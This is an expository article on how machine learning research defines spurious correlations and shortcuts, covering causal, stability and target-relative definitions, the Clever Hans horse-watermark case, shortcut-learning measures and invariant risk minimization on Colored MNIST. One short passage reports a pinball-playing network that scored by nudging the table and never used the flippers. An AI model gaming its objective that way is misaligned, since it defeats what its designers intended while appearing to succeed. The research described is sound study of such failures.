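# What makes a feature spurious: causal, stability-based and target-relative definitions

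## What a spurious correlation is, and three ways to define one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a property of the input and the correct answer that helps a model on its training data but that the model should not use. Few researchers would dispute this definition, but they disagree about what "should not" means and often don't say what they mean by it.

The usual setting is supervised learning. Each example has a label, the answer the model should learn to produce, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions closely match the labels. Nothing in this procedure specifies which properties of the input the model should use. Any property that helps predict the label is called a *cue*, whether or not it is right to use it.

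The standard example of a spurious correlation is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the training method of the same name. A neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs where most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It does well on these pictures but fails on easy ones of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

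The pasture cue can be called spurious for three different reasons. The first is that grass does not make an animal a cow, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. The second is that the link between cows and grass is unreliable, stronger in one country than in another. The third is that this model now has to label beach photographs, where the background doesn't help, even if relying on grass is fine in general. The cow example fits all three reasons, so using it does not establish which one a writer means. Arjovsky and colleagues give two in their introduction, describing spurious correlations first as unrelated to the causal explanation of interest, and then as correlations that we do not expect to hold in the future as they held in the past.

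*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, which is roughly a cue that a model relies on but shouldn't. It lists both a causal interpretation and one in which the cue fails when the data change. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed how papers use the word "spurious" and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition.

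### The older statistical meaning

Karl Pearson used the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for an error in handling ratios. Brett (2004) quotes his judgment that, for one author who had made this error, part of the correlation was "solely due to his arithmetic" and was spurious as a measure of any organic relationship.

The trap works like this. Take three quantities $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ that have nothing to do with each other, and divide the first two by the third. The ratios $X_1/X_3$ and $X_2/X_3$ will correlate, because an unusually large $X_3$ pulls both of them down at once. In the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, G. Udny Yule derived the approximate size of the effect. Write $v_i$ for the standard deviation of $X_i$ divided by its mean. Then

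$$\rho \approx \frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2+v_3^2)(v_2^2+v_3^2)}}$$

If the three $v_i$ are equal, this comes to 0.5. Yule gave the example of measuring three bones of the skeleton and grouping the measurements in threes at random. The correlation between the two ratios will still probably be about 0.5.

Pearson also used the word for correlations in mixtures. UCLA's lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* quotes him on heterogeneous groups that show no correlation separately but do when pooled. In a combined sample of six-year-olds and adults, height will correlate with vocabulary, even if it does so in neither group alone. The correlation then comes entirely from a third variable, age, rather than from the arithmetic.

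In *Spurious Correlation*, Simon (1954) asked how anyone could test for that situation. He answered that the two variables alone are never enough, so the investigator has to add other variables and equations and assume enough about this wider system to determine its parameters. The correlation is genuine if the two original variables are causally related in the wider system.

A small linear example shows why we need assumptions. Suppose $Z$ drives both $X$ and $Y$. Then $X$ and $Y$ correlate, and the correlation disappears once we hold $Z$ fixed. The same happens if $X$ drives $Z$ and $Z$ drives $Y$. The two systems can produce identical correlations, yet by Simon's test the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is spurious in the first and genuine in the second. We can tell the systems apart only with knowledge from outside the data, such as that $Z$ came after $X$.

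Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, writes that the tradition following Simon treats a correlation as spurious when it arises without a direct causal explanation. Bell and Wang add that such a correlation can come from coincidence in a finite sample as well as from a third variable. They also give an example of a correlation that is spurious in this sense but can still be useful for prediction. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and night light correlate. The correlation is spurious in the causal sense because altering the tide would not brighten the night. It is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from night light might do quite well.

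### Distributions, graphs and interventions

The modern definitions rely on a few precise terms, most of which the cow example can illustrate. Let $Y$ be the label (cow or camel) and $B$ the background (grass or no grass). The *joint distribution* $P(Y,B)$ gives the share of photographs with each combination of label and background, for instance 40% cows on grass. The *conditional distribution* $P(Y \mid B)$ gives the share of each label among photographs with a given background, for instance the share of grassy photographs that show cows.

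An *environment* is a set of conditions under which data are collected, such as a hospital, a country or a year, with its own distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, where green pasture appears in 80% of cow photographs in the first and 90% in the second. Suppose also that half of all photographs show cows and the other half show camels, and that one camel in ten stands on grass. The *target distribution* is the distribution of the data on which the model will be used or judged. In this example, the target data are beach photographs, half of them of cows, with no grass in any of them.

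| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Beach album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cow photographs with grass | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Share of grass photographs with a cow | 0.89 | 0.90 | no grass photographs |
| Share of photographs without grass that show a cow | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first row goes from label to cue, and the other two go from cue to label, the direction a classifier needs. A ten-point gap in the first row becomes about one point in the second and eight in the third.

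A target can differ from the training data in more than one way. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, a change in how common each label is, from mechanism shift, a change in what the inputs with a given label look like. An album with nine camels for every cow would show subpopulation shift. The beach album shows mechanism shift, because it has as many cows as before but they stand somewhere else.

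To explain why cows and grass go together, researchers draw a *causal graph*, with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces this kind of modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. In a graph for the photographs, arrows might run from a region's climate to the animals people keep there and to what grows on the ground. Such a common cause produces *confounding*, an association between two variables when neither affects the other.

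*Selection* instead produces an association through the choice of examples. If a picture library keeps only typical photos, with cows on grass and camels on sand, its collection will show a strong link between animal and background even if the two animals stand on grass equally often in the world. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link between cows and pastures in their example to selection, though climate could also explain it.

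An *intervention*, written $do(B=b)$, sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the rest of the process as it is. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable, as Hitchcock (2018) describes in *Supplement to Causal Models*. In Country 1, ordinary conditioning gives $P(\text{cow} \mid \text{no grass}) = 0.18$. But if someone led every animal in the country onto sand and photographed it there, half of the pictures would show cows, so $P(\text{cow} \mid do(\text{no grass}))$ is 0.50. As Bell and Wang point out, a training set is a snapshot, so researchers who want the second number have to infer it from observational data using assumptions.

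Last, prediction can go in either direction along the causal arrows. *Causal prediction* predicts an effect from its cause, such as lung disease from smoking, and *anti-causal prediction* predicts a cause from its effect, such as influenza from a fever. It can be hard to tell which kind a task is. Eisenstein observes that with text, the label caused the text if the writer had the label in mind, but the text caused the label if an annotator read the text to choose the label.

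### The causal definition

A cue is spurious in the causal sense if it predicts the label although intervening on the cue does not change the label:

$$P(Y \mid do(B=b)) = P(Y \mid do(B=b')) \quad \text{for all } b, b'$$

while $P(Y \mid B=b)$ does vary with $b$. In Country 1 the interventional probability of a cow is 0.50 with grass and 0.50 without, against observed values of 0.89 and 0.18, so grass qualifies.

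People often shorten this to "the cue is non-causal", which is ambiguous. It can mean that the cue is *not a cause* of the label, or that there is *no causal link at all* between them, in either direction or through a chain of other variables. The formula expresses only the first, weaker condition. The second also requires that intervening on the label leave the cue unchanged, so that $P(B \mid do(Y=y))$ is the same for every $y$. Fever, for example, is an effect of influenza and not a cause of it. A patient whose fever is brought down with a tablet still has influenza, so by the formula fever is spurious in the causal sense. Yet fever and influenza are causally related, and by Simon's test their correlation is genuine.

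Arjovsky and colleagues have a toy model with both sorts of variable in it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise}, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise}$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect. Replacing the third equation with "$X_2$ equals one million", one of the changes they consider, does not change $Y$, so $X_2$ is non-causal on the first reading. It does not count as non-causal on the second, because a change to $Y$ directly changes $X_2$.

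In the cow example, the pixels of a photograph are effects of whatever was in front of the camera. Painting a hump onto a picture of a cow does not change the animal's species. So if the label is the animal's species, the "not a cause" reading makes both the grass and the animal's shape spurious, and nobody wants to count shape as spurious. One solution is to use the "no causal link" reading, under which only the grass is spurious, because the animal causes its own shape in the picture but does not cause the pasture. Another is to define the label as whatever an annotator writes down after looking at the picture, which makes shape a cause of the label.

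### The stability definition

A cue is spurious in the stability sense if the distribution of the label given the cue differs between environments:

$$P_e(Y \mid B=b) \neq P_{e'}(Y \mid B=b) \quad \text{for some environments } e, e' \text{ and some value } b$$

The table shows that grass is also spurious under this definition, mainly because of the photographs without it (0.18 in one country and 0.10 in the other). The definition doesn't require a causal graph, but it does require data separated by source, and data from different sources are commonly mixed. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the NIST handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other, which removes the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

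Whether a cue counts as spurious in this sense also depends on which environments are included. If all the photographs come from Country 1, no cue can count as spurious, because there is no other environment to compare it with.

### The target-relative definition

A cue is spurious relative to a named target if it adds information about the label beyond the core features in the training distribution $P$, and adds none in the target distribution $Q$:

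$$P(Y \mid C, B) \neq P(Y \mid C) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(Y \mid C, B) = Q(Y \mid C)$$

$C$ stands for the *core features*, the part of the input that the model should use. When a photograph is too blurred for the animal's shape to help identify it, grass in the background raises the probability that the animal is a cow from 0.50 to 0.89 in Country 1. In the beach album, no picture has grass, so the background adds no information.

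Applying the formula requires first specifying the core features. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) splits the input into core features, such as the foreground, and treats all the rest as spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) uses the definition of the object. Limbs are core for "dog" because they are always part of what a dog is, while things that only tend to appear alongside an object, such as food or flowers, are not core. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) uses a statistical criterion, identifying the robust features with a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compact summary of the input that keeps everything useful for predicting the label. On that paper's account, such a summary leaves out whether a sentence contains a negation, because "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean the same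 and only the first has a negation. The right-hand half of the formula means only that $C$ is sufficient in the target.

The left-hand half of the formula causes more trouble. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes images of digits in which every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test images, the patch's position is random. If the digits are legible, their shapes already determine which are even, so the patch adds no information beyond the core features, even in training. Taken literally, the target-relative formula therefore does not count the patch as spurious, although the example looks like a textbook case for that definition.

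The obvious fix is to count only the information that a given kind of model can extract from the core features. *Beyond Distribution Shift* uses a notion of usable information of this sort. Whether a feature counts as spurious can then depend on the model. A network that takes in the whole image with every pixel in its place learned to predict the label from the position of the patch, and did badly on the test images. The patch did not hurt the performance of another network, which cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results.

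## Horse photographs and the words shortcut, artifact, bias and Clever Hans

A cue that misleads one model but not another has also turned up in real photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifiers had to identify which of 20 kinds of object each picture contained. One classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

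That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that describes small patches of a picture numerically, summarises the descriptions and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It summarises eight regions separately, including the four quarters of the picture, so it can learn that a pattern matters in one corner. The other classifier was a deep neural network. The table gives their average precision, a score out of 100 for how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it.

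| Class | Fisher vector model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

In hindsight, the horse row looks odd, because the Fisher vector model is far behind on the other four-legged animals. But a researcher who saw only the horse scores would have had no reason to prefer either model, and the tags went unnoticed for almost a decade.

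Lapuschkin and colleagues found them with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output $f(\mathbf{x})$ among the pixels of the input. Each pixel $p$ gets a relevance $R_p$, and the relevances add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

A heatmap of these values shows which parts of the picture contributed most. On some horse photographs, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest on the tag in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse photographs in the collection turned out to have similar tags at the bottom.

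They also removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model then no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector model correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it found one after they pasted the tag onto the picture.

These edits prove that the tag can decide an answer, but not that it decides most answers. Four in five horse photographs have no tag, and the model could not have scored 80 without finding many of those. When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically grouped the heatmaps of the horse photographs, they found that the model also used other features to answer "horse", such as a horse with its rider, or the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. In two further groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, the model used the tag.

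The comparison with the network isn't controlled either. The network had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with classes for zebras and sorrel horses, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one. It was also flawed, because it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

### Five words for one tag

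Clever Hans, a horse that could supposedly count, was a scientific sensation around 1900. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* explains that he was responding to tiny signals from his handler and audience. The psychologist Beran retold the story in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (2012) because colleagues were still running animal experiments without proper controls for such signals.

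Lapuschkin and colleagues call the tag an artifact, a spurious correlation and a case of Clever Hans behaviour. All three terms fit, but they describe different things.

The word *artifact* refers to how people made the data. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. The tag would be an artifact even if nobody had trained a model on the collection. The blue padding is also an artifact, but it comes from preparing the pictures for training.

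*Spurious correlation* refers to a relation in the data, here between the tag and the label "horse". The tag is spurious in the causal sense because pasting it onto a picture of a car does not turn the car into a horse. Applying the stability definition requires photographs from a second source, such as another website.

Under the target-relative definition, whether the tag is spurious depends on the target. The PASCAL VOC test photographs come from the same crawl as the training photographs, so the tag helps on both and is not spurious relative to the test set. It is spurious relative to a collection in which tags are just as common on pictures without horses, or to one with no tags at all. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* predicts that models like this one "will certainly fail" in the real world, where horses do not have copyright signs on them. That seems too strong, because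 in a collection without tags the Fisher vector model would have to rely on riders and hurdles, as it already does for many of the horses in PASCAL VOC.

*Shortcut* describes what a model has learned. The usual definition comes from *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, a 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to "transfer to more challenging testing conditions, such as real-world scenarios" (quoted in Bell and Wang). Researchers also use the word for the cue behind the rule, if a trained model relies on it. The tag is therefore a shortcut for the Fisher vector model but not for the network. Some papers blur the difference between a rule and a correlation. *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (Murali, Yu and colleagues, 2023) restates the Geirhos definition as one about spurious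 correlations that exist in benchmarks but do not hold under harder conditions.

*Clever Hans* refers to getting right answers for the wrong reason. People usually discover such cases by inspecting how the model works, because the test score doesn't reveal them. The term can also cover cases that don't involve spurious correlations. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that plays a pinball video game. It scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a switch, and never used the flippers. They describe this, like the horse tag, as something people would consider cheating. But nudging the table does cause the points, so the strategy isn't spurious in the causal sense.

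*Bias* has at least three meanings. In statistics it means a systematic error, for instance in a sample that does not represent its population. PASCAL VOC is biased in this sense if its horse pictures have tags more often than horse pictures in general. In discussions of fairness, bias means unjust treatment of a group of people. Bell and Wang's example is CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which 95% of the pictures of blond people show women, so models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. The horse tag involves no bias of this kind. The third meaning is a learner's preference for some cues over others, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the Fisher vector model developed a strong bias towards using the watermark.

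Many papers use these words interchangeably. The abstract of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) mentions biases, artifacts or errors in the data and, within two sentences, a Clever Hans predictor that relies on spurious correlations. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* has a table with a single column for "spurious feature/shortcut". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues) describes "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous in the literature but different in emphasis. "Spurious" often refers to features that got into a badly constructed dataset by accident, and "shortcut" to features that a model easily comes to rely on.

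### How 287 papers justify the word

Bell and Wang tried to find out what researchers have in mind when they object to a correlation. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 of these at random and removed low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections", a component of some neural networks. This left 49 papers, and they added 16 frequently cited ones from the bibliographies.

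Both read and coded these 65 papers, compared notes and settled on four common justifications, which they call frames. With a research assistant, they then went through the other 513 papers, found 222 relevant and applied the same codes to them.

| Frame | Models should use correlations that ... | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
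| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal | are causal | 12 | 4% |

The counts add up to 375 because a paper can have more than one code.

Generalizability is closest to the stability and target-relative definitions, but Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify where a correlation has to hold. They add that it can't be required to hold everywhere, because every correlation is absent from some possible distribution and would therefore be spurious.

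Calling part of an image irrelevant is similarly incomplete without saying which labels are in use. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a kind of fish. The only correct label is "tench", and the angler counts as irrelevant background because the list of 1,000 labels has no entry for people who fish.

The frames can also classify the same feature differently. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so the mention of such a group is a stable cue for toxic text. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as non-spurious. But a moderation system that uses the cue will penalise innocent posts that mention the group, so the cue is objectionable under the harmfulness frame. Conversely, the horse tag is irrelevant to the task and no human would use it, but it does no obvious harm.

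The survey is good evidence that published papers seldom rely on a causal definition, but weaker evidence about what researchers believe. A paper can open with a model that failed on new data and then use a causal graph, so how it is coded depends on which part the reader takes as the justification. The search terms would also have missed papers that use only "artifact", "dataset bias" or "Clever Hans", so the survey can't show whether people who prefer those words mean something different by them. The frames describe reasons in prose, so two papers under generalizability may have incompatible formulas.

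### Two formulas that look like opposites

*UNMASK* and *CARMO* show how far apart the formulas can be. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present software that looks for spurious correlations in text datasets. They define a "spurious correlation or data artifact" as a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ such that

$$P_{tr}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{tr}(Y=y)$$

where $P_{tr}$ is the training distribution. The attribute might be that a text contains the word "never".

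Every useful cue satisfies this condition. A picture with a mane and four hooves is more likely than average to have the label "horse", so by the formula a horse's own shape would be spurious. In practice, the software also prompts a language model to propose surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, and it can drop a pattern that occurs in a very large share of a label's examples because it is probably part of what the label means. The judgment that a model should not use a cue therefore comes from the prompt and the filters, since the formula only establishes that the cue is predictive. The formula also doesn't account for where the correlation came from, which is all that the word "artifact" adds.

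*UNMASK* clearly distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. One of its datasets, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. That figure describes the dataset, so it would be the same whatever model we trained.

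To find out whether a given model relies on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava first take texts that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests, and check whether the model still favours the suggested label. If it does, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. The effect is the change in the probability of the suggested label between the original text $x$ and the rewritten text $x'$:

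$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

If the probability falls by enough on average, the model was relying on the pattern. Of ten patterns in MNLI, the language model BERT relied on nine and its relative RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on patterns tied to contradiction that BERT used. In a sentiment task, the same procedure found correlations in the data, but the model did not rely on them. When a text contained several of the patterns, however, the rewriting removed them together by default, so some of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another.

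Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, work on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Let $R$ be the true quality of an answer and $s$ a criterion for judging it, such as whether it uses bullet points. They call the criterion spurious if

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(s,R)| \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. So in *UNMASK* a cue is spurious if it is associated with the answer, and in *CARMO* if it is not.

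The formulas don't conflict, because they refer to different data. The one in *UNMASK* refers to the training data. The one in *CARMO* contains a single, unnamed distribution, but Gupta and colleagues explain that a spurious feature may have correlated with quality in training and become irrelevant after the distribution changed, so the covariance has to be the one in the new data. Suppose, for example, that half of all answers use bullet points and half of all answers are good, both in training and afterwards.

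| | Share of bulleted answers that are good | Cov(*s*, *R*) | *UNMASK* formula | *CARMO* formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70% | 0.10 | spurious | not spurious |
| New questions | 50% | 0 | not spurious | spurious |

Each formula gives the intended verdict only in its own row. Murali and colleagues put the two halves together and call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. (Covariance is also a weaker test than the one in *UNMASK*. If medium-length answers are the best and short and long ones are equally poor, length can have zero covariance with quality and still predict it.)

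Leaving the distribution unnamed causes a problem for one theorem in *CARMO*. According to the theorem, a linear reward model with only relevant criteria has a lower error than one with the same number of criteria, some of them spurious. But the theorem assumes that the spurious criteria have almost no covariance with quality and are unrelated to the relevant ones. A least-squares fit to such data gives spurious criteria, such as bullet points, almost no weight, so the second model does worse because it has fewer useful criteria.

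Gupta and colleagues set out to explain a different failure. In their opening example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a superficial outline, because the model learned in training that lists go with good answers. This can happen only if lists predict quality in one distribution but not in another.

### Cues that are hard to learn

Murali and colleagues argue that not all spurious correlations are shortcuts, because a model may not use a cue that is hard to learn. Suppose a model is trained to classify images of numbers as odd or even, and each image has a second number in the corner that is prime if the main number is odd and composite if it is even. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but telling primes from composites is harder than telling odd from even, so the model does not use the corner number.

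They therefore make ease of learning part of the definition. A spurious feature $s$ is a potential shortcut for a model $M$ if predicting $s$ from the input $X$ is easier for that model than predicting the label $y$:

$$\Psi_M(X \to s) < \Psi_M(X \to y)$$

where $\Psi_M$ is the difficulty of a task for $M$ on the training distribution. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles.

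In the experiment, the bottom half of each image was the core feature and the top half was a cue that always matched the label. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained and then tested on ordinary images and on images with the top half blanked out. The table shows average accuracy over four runs, with the prediction depth of each half in brackets.

| Core feature | Cue | Ordinary test images | Cue blanked out |
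|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes (3.9) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Clothes (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Digits (2.2) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The ordinary test accuracies are nearly identical. When the cue was removed, the network did almost as well as before if the cue had been the harder half, but its accuracy fell to chance in two of the other three cases. This strongly supports the claim that a perfect correlation in the data is not enough to create a shortcut. The last row is less clear because the patch was the easiest cue of all, yet accuracy without it still averaged 69% (±20 points between runs). Ease of learning therefore doesn't guarantee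 reliance either.

The definition doesn't quite fit the experiment. The cue always matched the label, so predicting the cue and predicting the label are the same task on the training data. Neither can be easier than the other, so if the definition is read literally, none of the six cues was a potential shortcut. The numbers in brackets are the difficulties of the two halves as separate datasets. Comparing these is sensible, but it requires data in which each half appears without the other.

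Real cues are also rarely perfect. Hermann and colleagues independently varied a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) and its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it). In their synthetic data, the core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other feature was usually less predictive but more available, for instance because it had a larger amplitude.

Since both features are informative, even the best possible classifier for this data makes some use of the less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only the excess:

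$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Linear models showed little of this bias. Networks with even one nonlinear layer showed more, and deeper networks showed more still. When a feature was available enough, a network relied on it more than on a more predictive one. The measure makes "should not" a matter of degree, with the training distribution as the standard. A model that used the horse tag exactly as much as the PASCAL VOC data warrant would therefore have a shortcut bias of zero, even though it might still classify a car with the tag as a horse.

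Relying on a cue can also make a network lose information about the object in the photograph. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, built a controlled version of the horse tag by blending a handwritten digit into the upper left corner of small photographs. In most of the training pictures, the digit matched the class. They compared networks trained with and without the matching digits by their errors on clean pictures, and retrained parts of the networks to see where the extra errors came from. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the digit, and later layers mainly by losing information about the object.

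A 2026 paper tries to define a shortcut by comparing two features directly. For features $\alpha$ and $\beta$, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* considers pairs of inputs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$. On those pairs,

$$S_\alpha = P(\text{model gives both the same label}) - P(\text{both have the same true label})$$

and $S_\beta$ is the same quantity on pairs that differ in $\beta$ but agree in $\alpha$. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and half the difference is the size of the "shortcut bias", which is not the same measure as the one Hermann and colleagues use. Let $\alpha$ be the tag and $\beta$ the presence of a horse. A car with a tag and a car without one have the same true label, so a model that calls one of them a horse lowers $S_\alpha$.

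The paper proves that if a task has a core feature, meaning one that matches the label exactly, then any model whose accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. It concludes that models almost inevitably risk shortcut learning. But this definition of a shortcut is too broad to support that conclusion. Suppose a model makes mistakes completely at random on 10% of inputs, and let $\alpha$ be an arbitrary feature, such as whether the pixel values add up to an even number. The model gives two inputs with the same true label the same answer if it is right on both or wrong on both, which has probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so $S_\alpha = -0.18$. It gives two inputs with different labels the same answer if it is wrong on exactly one of them, so $S_\beta = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

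By the definition, the parity of the pixel sum is a shortcut with a bias of 0.18, even though the model does not use it. This can happen because the two inputs in a pair are different pictures, and the model's outputs for them may differ for reasons unrelated to $\alpha$. Ravuru and Srivastava largely avoid this problem by comparing each text with an edited copy of itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues did the same with a horse photograph when they removed its tag.

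## Coloured digits and stability across environments

There was no second source of horse photographs in which to check whether tags and horses appear together. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this problem by building Colored MNIST, a dataset in which they chose how strongly the cue was linked to the label. They used it to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that tries to keep only the cues whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

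They started from the greyscale handwritten digits of MNIST and made each example in three steps.

1. The digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 get the preliminary label 1.
2. Each preliminary label flips with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. The final label sets the colour, red for 1 and green for 0, except that the colour flips with probability $p$. This rate is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

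If the two groups of digits are equally common, the shares come out as follows.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of digits 5–9 with label 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of red digits with label 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of green digits 5–9 with label 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Colour is spurious in the stability sense and shape is not, because the second row changes between environments and the first row stays the same. But colour is the better cue in training. Whether step 2 flipped a digit's label can't be inferred from its shape, so a classifier that recognises every digit still predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour alone predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

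Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments and measured their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the pooled training data. The resulting network relied mainly on colour, and did much worse than guessing once the colours reversed. It also used other information, since colour alone would have given 10% accuracy on the test. No rule based on shape and colour can average more than 85% accuracy in training, so the network had presumably also memorised some of the flipped labels.

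The IRM network still lost four points between training and test, which suggests that it used colour a little. Its 66.9% may also be inflated. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network that did best when they counted the test environment too. That selection is impossible without the test data. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues still reached about 67% in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) when they chose the strength of IRM's penalty on held-out training data. This only partly answers the objection, because they took most other settings from the original work and considered only large penalties.

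### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input $X$ into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average error in environment $e$. A representation gives an *invariant predictor* if one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

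With the usual measures of error, the best prediction is the expected label given the features. The condition is therefore equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both environments. A representation that gives only the group of the digit passes, because the expected label for 5–9 is always 0.75. One that also keeps the colour fails, because for green digits from 5 to 9 the value is 0.43 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

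A representation that maps every picture to the same value also passes, since half of the labels are 1 in every environment. IRM therefore searches for the representation with the lowest training error among those that pass.

The toy model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ shows how this works with numbers. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise with the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is their covariance divided by the variance of $X_2$:

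$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+1}$$

| Variables used | Coefficients, $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

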